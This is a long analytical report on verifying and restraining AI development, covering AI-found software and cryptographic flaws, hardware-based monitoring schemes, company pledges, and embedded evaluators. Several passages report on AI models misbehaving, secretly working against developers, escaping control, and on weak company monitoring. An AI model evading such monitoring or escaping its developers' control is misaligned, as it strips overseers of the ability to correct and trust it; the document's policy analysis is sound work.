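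Shorter lives for flaws would strengthen the case for reporting them. If h rose to 50 per cent in the earlier example, the yearly cost of keeping a flaw would rise from $34 million to $255 million. Shorter lives would also give owners a reason to attack sooner. In the earlier die-roll example, the owner of a flaw did best to wait for a 3 or higher. If persistence, the chance that an unused flaw still works a year later, fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the owner would do best to attack on any roll, however low the stakes. If stealth, the chance that the flaw survives being used, also fell, from 0.4 to 0.25, the owner would do best to wait for a 2 or higher.

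AI also makes lost flaws easier to replace. RAND estimated that one American programme would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working, largely because flaws expire unpredictably. A model that finds new flaws cheaply could lower that cost. A state could then give up its entire stockpile and rebuild it in weeks, so a limit on the number of flaws it holds would constrain it even less than it does now. Access to the best models would matter more, which is why Uren (2026), in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, argued that the NSA and the military's Cyber Command need the models of every American AI company.

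*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) summarizes an article by Melissa Hathaway, who calls for governments, software makers and emergency teams to coordinate internationally on disclosing and repairing software flaws. She also writes that AI tools for finding flaws are emerging in both the United States and China. Both countries would gain from repairing the software they share, but each would have to report flaws it could have used against the other.

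### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

AI has also begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic used Mythos to attack HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both attacks openly, because neither affected systems in use.

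The companies handled a more serious discovery differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

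Mathematical flaws can't be patched, so every bank, government and phone maker that relies on the affected method has to replace it, which can take years. Publishing the details now would help attackers throughout that time. Announcing only that the flaws exist tells attackers much less and still gives everyone a reason to switch.

Rivals can still learn from the joint statement that there is something to find and that it lies outside the post-quantum standards. This hint is less precise than the kind described to Ablon and Bogart, who were told that experienced exploit developers can find a flaw once they hear which part of a program contains it. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American companies are not the only ones doing such research.

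The secrecy also makes the danger hard for outsiders to judge. On 2 December the NSA had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while in a joint notice it and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

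Other governments also have reason to worry because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. If the weaknesses allow it to read encrypted messages, it could read those of any country that is slow to switch, as well as messages it has already recorded. No outsider can check whether it does. The public warning is some evidence of restraint, since an agency that mainly wanted to read foreign messages would have gained more by keeping quiet. But American networks were exposed too, and the NSA could not have warned their owners to switch without also warning its targets.

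## Monitoring AI development without exposing its secrets

Outsiders know about the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 only because Anthropic and OpenAI announced them. Satellite photographs could not have shown what the companies' unreleased models were able to do. The data centres that train such models are much easier to find, because they fill large buildings, draw as much electricity as a city and use chips that come from only a few factories. Most proposals for monitoring AI therefore start with the hardware. It is hard to use the hardware to check whether a country is keeping to an agreement without also learning how it builds its models.

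### Visible hardware and hidden models

Developers need chips, data and algorithms to build an AI model, and only the chips are physical objects. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, so a whole model fits on a portable drive.

| Part of AI development | What outsiders can see | After a rival learns the details | Resemblance to civilian activity |
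|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their power supply | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | They still work, but the rival knows how much computing the country can do and where to attack it | Very close: one site may serve customers, researchers and the army |
| Advanced chips | The factories that make them, but not where each chip ends up | They still work | Complete: armies and companies use the same chips |
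| Model weights | Nothing | The owner's copy still works, but a rival that copies it has the same model | Very close |
| Training methods | Very little | They still work, but the rival can use them too | Very close |
| Unreleased models and their use inside the company | Very little | The rival can prepare for what the model can do, or hurry to match it | Very close |

Unlike a leaked zero-day vulnerability, leaked weights keep working for both the owner and the thief, so the owner loses its lead but keeps the capability. A country that is further ahead would therefore lose more from a careless inspection.

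Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into the "dead zone", where inspectors cannot tell military from civilian use and inspections reveal too much sensitive information. A limit on the size of training runs would remove the need to tell the two uses apart, because it would apply to every large run, whoever ordered it. Inspections would still reveal too much, however, since the same data centre may also serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies.

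### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how soon others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures how far each open model lags by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same test score. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

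The gap is wider for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based that October estimate on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists his study, also has a May estimate of four months for general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

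All these figures start from the day a closed model became available. Companies may have had the same abilities privately for months before that, so their real lead is probably longer. Even a six-month lead can matter, because only about eight months passed between the first time a model took over the institute's small test network and the report that two models had beaten its hardest test network.

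A short lead makes inspections less harmful to the leader, because much of what an inspector might learn would soon be out of date. But it also makes cheating more tempting for a follower, which has less catching up to do.

### Two precedents from nuclear arms control

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked much the same in its canister. American inspectors therefore monitored the gate of the Votkinsk factory that made the SS-25. They measured what came out and X-rayed part of each missile, which was enough to rule out an SS-20 without revealing the whole design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the neutron detector they used at missile bases. It could distinguish the missiles because the SS-20's three warheads gave off a different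 pattern of neutrons from the SS-25's single warhead.

These sensors worked because the banned missile differed from the permitted one in a simple physical way. Nobody has found an equally simple difference between a dangerous AI model and a harmless one. Fujimoto and Benz point out that researchers cannot yet read a model's internal workings well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

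Physicists have also worked on checking warheads before dismantling. The inspector has to know that each container holds a real warhead, but may not learn the design, which could help an enemy work out how to disable the weapon. One answer is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Wellerstein (2016), in *Secrecy, verification, and purposeful ignorance*, describes a version from Princeton that works like a photograph and its negative:

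1. The host secretly loads a set of detectors with the "negative" of the reading that a real warhead should give.
2. The inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on a warhead already known to be real and which to use on the container.
3. The host sends neutrons through both objects, which adds the "photograph" to each set of detectors.
4. If both objects are the same, every detector ends up with a uniform reading. A fake leaves a visible pattern.

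The inspector sees only uniform readings, so learns nothing about the warhead's design. The inspector also chooses at random which detectors to use on which warhead, so a host that loads detectors to suit a fake risks having them used on the real one. The Princeton group tried the method in 2016 with seven detectors, but no treaty has used it. Proposals for monitoring AI also use random choice and uniform results.

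### Finding the sites and counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the task of locating chips from that of checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. A government can start locating chips without anyone's permission. Satellites can photograph new data centres and detect their heat, and the power supply gives a rough idea of how much computing they can do. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 monitoring and enforcement methods and considered coarse power monitoring usable today. Such monitoring reveals little that the host has not already exposed, but it cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling, and Ansari found no published study of its false alarm rate.

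A chip inventory requires cooperation. The factory gives each advanced chip an identity number, and each owner reports where the chip is and when it is sold or scrapped. Inspectors can then visit and count the chips. Chips could also help to prove where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question, the chip signs an answer, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. He expects both the registry and the location check to need engineering but no new science.

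An inventory shows where the declared chips are but cannot by itself rule out undeclared ones. Barnett expects the greatest difficulty with chips in military data centres and those sold before the registry began. An inventory also reveals to rivals how much computing power a country has. Even so, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that accounting for chips would be less intrusive than accounting for electricity or algorithms.

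The next step is to declare large training runs in advance. European Union law already presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks, and from 2023 to January 2025 a US executive order required reports on runs above 10²⁶. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach the American threshold in 29 days, while 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. A run of that size is therefore hard to overlook. But both rules relied on developers' own figures, which neither the EU nor the US government could check independently. Rivals could also learn from a declaration when a new model is coming and roughly how large it will be.

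In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely mostly on such reports and on checks triggered by particular events. On their 0-to-100 verification scale, the 1987 missile treaty scores 53.74 and the Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.82.

### Checking what the chips did

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including rapid progress in algorithms and a need to monitor small data centres and secret government work. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

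One approach is to have a protected part of the chip record which program is running and sign the record with a key that the manufacturer built in. The signature shows which program ran on which chip, and ideally reveals nothing about the data. Nvidia's recent chips can do this, but Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the protection did not yet extend across many chips at once, as frontier training would require. A tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations does not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that one would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Governments would also have to trust chips that a rival's companies had designed.

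Sensors outside the chips avoid that last problem but reveal less. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation a power meter could not rule out. For one type of Nvidia chip, the worst case was 116 per cent of the machine's capacity for the kind of work its owner had declared. With several additional checks, including re-running the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is still equivalent to 5,900 chips, which in the earlier example would reach the American threshold in about 16 months.

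A third design records everything that enters or leaves the data centre. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it roughly as follows:

1. Devices on every data cable compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the traffic. The verifier receives the hashes and the owner keeps the traffic.
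2. Later, the verifier picks some records at random and asks for the originals.
3. The owner takes them to a sealed set of computers with no outside connection. These computers check the originals against the hashes and repeat the work.
4. The computers release only an answer in a form that both sides have agreed on, such as whether the work followed the rules.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each can compute the hashes on its own equipment and the two can compare results. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors. Nobody has built it, but in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) expected a small team of engineers to need a few months to demonstrate the device on the cables.

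Random checks can be sparse because a cheat has to escape all of them. If the verifier checks each record with probability p and a forbidden project leaves n records, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a thousand and n at 5,000, the chance is 99.3 per cent, if the check recognizes every forbidden record it examines. False alarms add up in the same way. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so an error rate of one in a million would produce at least one false alarm a day. He wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch until they can attribute it to a fault or to cheating. Iraq's experience with inspectors suggests that this procedure would matter as much as the equipment.

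### Proofs that reveal only a yes or no

The sealed computers would be unnecessary if the owner could prove mathematically that it had followed the rules. The owner would first publish a hash of the model, which commits it to that model without revealing it. After running the model, the owner would produce a zero-knowledge proof that the model matching the hash gave the stated result. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights.

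In practice such proofs reveal slightly more than yes or no. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for proving how a company ran its model, lists what still leaks, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning and the dates of updates, though customers can mostly see these already. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites mathematical limits on how short proofs can be for some kinds of computation, even when nothing has to be kept private.

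Proving how a company trained a model is harder because training takes far more computation. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes recording hashes as training proceeds, so that a verifier only has to check the hashing, which takes little computation. But the verifier needs the full starting state of the training run, which a company may want to keep secret. Ansari judged that proofs of training still need basic development.

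A proof also covers only the computation it describes, so it cannot show that the owner didn't train another model elsewhere. Even with perfect cryptography, verification would require a reliable chip inventory.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that software can monitor AI development without exposing its secrets. A human inspector remembers whatever he sees, but both sides can read a computer program line by line and confirm that it reveals only the agreed result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this by inspecting code together, then running it on private data from more than one organization without showing the data to the others. The verifier needs secrecy too, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

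Harack thinks existing chips are good enough for checking commercial models but would not trust them against American or Chinese intelligence agencies. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides guard. Both sides would want to examine every device in the centre, given the American antennas hidden in UNSCOM's equipment.

### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

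In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no instrument could say whether three visits were enough. The treaty they signed that year left underground tests out. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes this as a warning for AI. He argues that three familiar problems feed each other:

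- Because of the transparency–security trade-off, the monitored state restricts the data it provides.
- The restrictions leave doubt, and opponents of the agreement at home use the doubt to demand stricter verification.
- Stricter verification needs more access, which makes the monitored state more afraid of spying.

AI can speed up this cycle. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and job advertisements. The monitored state also has to consider what a better model could infer from the same records in five years. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises both the chance of detecting cheating and what the monitoring state could gain in a conflict.

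Daley therefore asks for "filterability". The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they happen to see would not be enough. By contrast, a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require its technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. This would let both governments draw their own conclusions, but each would also learn everything the other had disclosed.

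The cycle is a plausible danger but not an inevitable one. Better satellites helped make the 1972 missile agreements possible, and the sensors of 1987 let the superpowers accept inspectors at a missile factory. Both technologies measured something narrow. Daley concedes that researchers have so far measured and reduced such leaks only in six limited tasks, and that it remains a conjecture that filtering would work against a determined state. Filtering also cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with what they know from other sources. Daley and Harack want much the same technology, but Daley expects the argument over how much certainty is enough to continue even after the technology works.

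### The argument that AI cannot be verified

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, reject arms control for AI. Classical arms control counts weapons and caps their number. Dodge and Hochberg call applying this to AI a "category error" because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change an inspector could see. According to a closing note, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument. They also expect China to cheat while American law holds American companies to the treaty, and they think China wants limits because it is behind.

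The first argument is strong against limits on what models do but weaker against limits on hardware. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want the United States to deny its adversaries advanced chips, including those already sold and those available over the internet. Enforcing that would require knowing where chips are and who uses them, much as a chip inventory would. They admit that current enforcement is leaky.

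The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a state may sign a treaty and cheat. But that treaty had no inspections, so the case is little evidence about a treaty with them. The point about China's motives is harder to answer. Daley accepts that a leader expecting a lasting monopoly would have no reason to join even a modest system of mutual warning.

### How long a limit on computing power would last

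A limit on training compute becomes weaker as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 after three years, for a training run of the same length. At the faster rate, it would take about 28 chips after two years and less than one chip after three years. The limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Barnett therefore also wants to restrict research that makes training more efficient, but this would be harder to verify because it would mean tracking and interviewing researchers.

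Models can also become more capable after training if they are given more computing time for each problem, and a limit on training does not cover this. If dangerous abilities need a great deal of computing time, monitored data centres would still be the only places to run them. But a model that took 10,000 chips or more to train may run on just a few, and no state could prove that it had deleted every copy. A limit is therefore much easier to enforce before anyone has trained the model.

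Growth in computing power would weaken a pause even if training methods stood still. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a leader and a follower that both stop developing new models while their data centres keep growing. If the follower secretly resumes, its monthly progress is roughly

A · 2^(t/12) + δG

where

- A is what its own research would achieve per month at the start of the pause;
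- t is the number of months since then, so that its research capacity doubles every year;
- G is its remaining distance from the leader;
- δ is the share of that distance it closes each month by learning from the leader's work.

In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind. If it cheats at once, it needs 12 months to catch up, and the leader has that long to notice and respond. After two years of pause, the follower's research capacity has quadrupled and it needs only 5.74 months. As that time shrinks, deterring the follower takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Joint safety research extends this limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause.

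These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They count only the money and effort that monitoring takes, and leave out the secrets it might expose. Doubling that money and effort would rule out an agreement from the start.

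## Restraints on AI that do not need inspection

Most of the equipment for monitoring AI data centres does not exist yet, and rivals would have to agree to install it. Companies and governments have tried restraints that do not require giving rivals access, such as pledges, rules on use, export controls and overseers who keep what they learn secret. Each has an older counterpart in arms control or intelligence. So far, most of these AI restraints bind only companies, and often only those in one country.

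### Company pledges to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it lacked the safeguards its policy required for them. It hoped competitors would copy the policy. In February 2026 it dropped the promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it judged both that it was in the lead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

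In 1991 President Bush gave up weapons that much of his government no longer wanted, and he could have brought many of them back. Anthropic, by contrast, had promised to hold back its main product, and a company that pauses alone may permanently lose customers and researchers.

In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Many governments attached similar reservations to the Geneva Protocol, so that their promise not to use gas held only as long as their enemies didn't use it. If every AI company reserves this right, they may all relax their safeguards to the level of the least careful one.

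Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. Companies have their own reasons to fix a model that misbehaves, so these slowdowns are weak evidence that companies would hold back a model that works well.

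Pledges between governments could hold if leaders came to see an AI system as dangerous to its owner, and if each side would notice in time when the other resumed work. Company pledges are no substitute. For example, the safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024 do not bind the Chinese army.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French President Macron. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine countries (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the totals as six countries and ten companies. The United States, China,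 Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the talks.

The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to support outside testing where appropriate. They also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels, and all the signatories promised to share information about serious incidents.

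The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for "tangible and immediate results" in areas including verification, but the signatories set no deadlines. They also agreed on no common limit to the risk a model may pose, so it would be hard to show that anyone had broken the agreement. The most specific promise is a shutdown mechanism, but only somebody inside the company could check it. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to bring in outside evaluators before the Call, so it probably changed little for them.

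An agreement like this could restrain rival states only if both the United States and China joined. Both belong to the G20, and Britain wants to bring international AI standards to that group in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the two countries moving apart. Even the G7's leaders left their own voluntary reporting scheme for AI companies out of their summit texts.

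Sharing incident alerts may be the easiest measure to extend to rivals, because a model that escapes its developer's control can harm other countries too. But an alert that explained how the model escaped could teach a rival how to attack the model's safeguards. Governments would probably have to agree beforehand on a short form that gives the type of incident and the systems at risk but leaves out the method of escape.

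### Human control of nuclear weapons and other rules on use

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first statement of its kind between the two countries. The presidents did not define human control or give a way to check it.

Neither leader gave up much by making the promise, since no president wants a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without him. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, W − V is small. The difference would grow if a government feared that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they could respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system for that situation, Perimeter, which could send launch orders after an attack had destroyed the high command, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to act. The Western public did not learn of it until the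 1990s. A government could hide an AI system in its nuclear command at least as easily.

The statement also leaves unclear how much a human decision can depend on AI. A president who has ten minutes to decide may rely on an AI system's assessment that missiles are on the way. He would still be making the decision, but mostly on the basis of the system's output.

Broader rules have attracted less support from the major powers. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a declaration on the responsible use of military AI, but the United States and China did not. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would be harder to enforce than a rule against attacking hospitals, because investigators can see which building was hit but usually cannot tell from the wreckage whether a person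 or a program chose the target. A software update can also turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

A ban on use can work without inspectors if armies have little need for the weapon. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had adopted them widely. The United States, Russia and China joined, and no army is known to have made such lasers a standard weapon since. An earlier ban on use failed. In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague prohibited shells that spread poison gas, but within three years of war breaking out in 1914, both sides were firing them.

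Companies can also set rules for how armies use their models, but only while their own government tolerates it. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the military.

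Rival states are most likely to follow rules on use if each side would rather avoid the forbidden act anyway and if others would see a violation. Each side would rather not let AI launch nuclear weapons, but others would not see whether a state had broken a ban on doing so. Attacks on power stations are visible, but those on Ukraine's grid show that a government at war may not want to keep a ban on them.

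### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Several companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

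Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. The committees and judges who oversee American surveillance do much the same with secret files.

Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI followed in November with four organizations, which it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ considerably:

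| Evaluator | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access, assessing the risks from its models | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions; METR may disclose these and whether its findings depend on them |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
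| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on models used only inside the company |
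| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studying the inner workings of models during training | Mostly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. A researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can confirm it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). An employee who wanted to report wrongdoing would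 therefore take a risk.

The restrictions may limit what the evaluators can conclude. By early December, Apollo was warning that they might prevent it from definitively answering its main questions, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

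The agreements have useful safeguards. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, and give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot. Readers can at least tell a clean result from one that OpenAI's restrictions made impossible to check.

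### What METR's reviews revealed

METR was already reviewing Anthropic's safety reports before it had staff inside the company. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the danger that models would pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the unredacted version of Anthropic's August report, without employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of safeguards or training.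 But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Although the unredacted report gave them only a little access, it also made them more pessimistic about Anthropic's monitoring of its models. Examples that the company had left out of the public version suggested that the monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a later, more in-depth assessment, for which METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and studied how much AI was speeding up AI research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3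 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the speed-up in research at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. "Less than 2" was accurate but gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

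METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public received METR's conclusion but had to trust its judgement of the evidence. The transparency–security trade-off appears even when the overseer is friendly, because anything made public is also available to rivals.

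Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has few staff and close social ties to the companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges is right that METR lacks the legal powers of bank supervisors, but the reviews show that it does criticize Anthropic in public. Cotra raises a different worry, that an auditor with full access may still have nothing firm to verify because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

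No arrangement of this kind would reassure China, which has no more reason to trust an American nonprofit than a secret American court. Overseers could work between rivals only if each government believed that the other's evaluators were competent and free to report a violation. The two sides might instead agree on evaluators from a third country and on a fixed list of questions that those evaluators could answer in public. But evaluators with access like an employee's would learn training methods, and both governments would suspect them of passing the methods on.

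### Chip export controls

Export controls need no consent from the country they restrain. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment for making them. The Netherlands and Japan, which make some of that equipment, later added their own controls. The rules have changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and a few months later allowed it again in return for a share of the revenue. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case approval of sales of the much stronger H200 if, among other conditions, exports to China stayed below half of the American sales volume.

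The controls have hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. Chinese factories still struggle to make comparable chips in large numbers. But the controls have not given American developers a long lead. By early December 2026 the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best public American ones. Without the controls, the Chinese model might have been level with them, or Chinese developers might have worked less hard on efficiency, and there is no way to test either possibility.

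Smuggling is one reason for the short gap. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips needed 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations; 140,000 similar chips gathered in one place would need about 21. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad.

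The Toshiba sale showed how long an illegal export can go unnoticed. Chips are easier to smuggle than nine-axis milling machines because they are small and their makers sell them by the million. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, while a shipyard needed only a few milling machines.

Controls work as long as a few allied countries make something that the rival needs and cannot replace. They also make later agreements harder. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aggressive American approach could lead to conflict and obstruct a global framework for AI safety. Controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and an international chip inventory would be harder to compile if many chips came from Chinese factories that outsiders could not visit.

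### Whistleblowers and resignations

Pasechnik's defection in 1989 exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme after satellites and diplomacy had failed to. AI companies employ thousands of people with inside knowledge, and a few laws now protect those who speak out. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It mainly covers staff who work on safety risks, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a problem may have less protection. The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI law since August 2026.

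Several insiders left AI companies that autumn. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

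Their warnings drew a great deal of public attention, but they differed from Pasechnik's because he described sites and weapons that his government had promised not to have. The AI companies had promised much less, so a resignation can show how worried the staff are without revealing a violation. If there were a clear rule, insiders could report specific violations of it.

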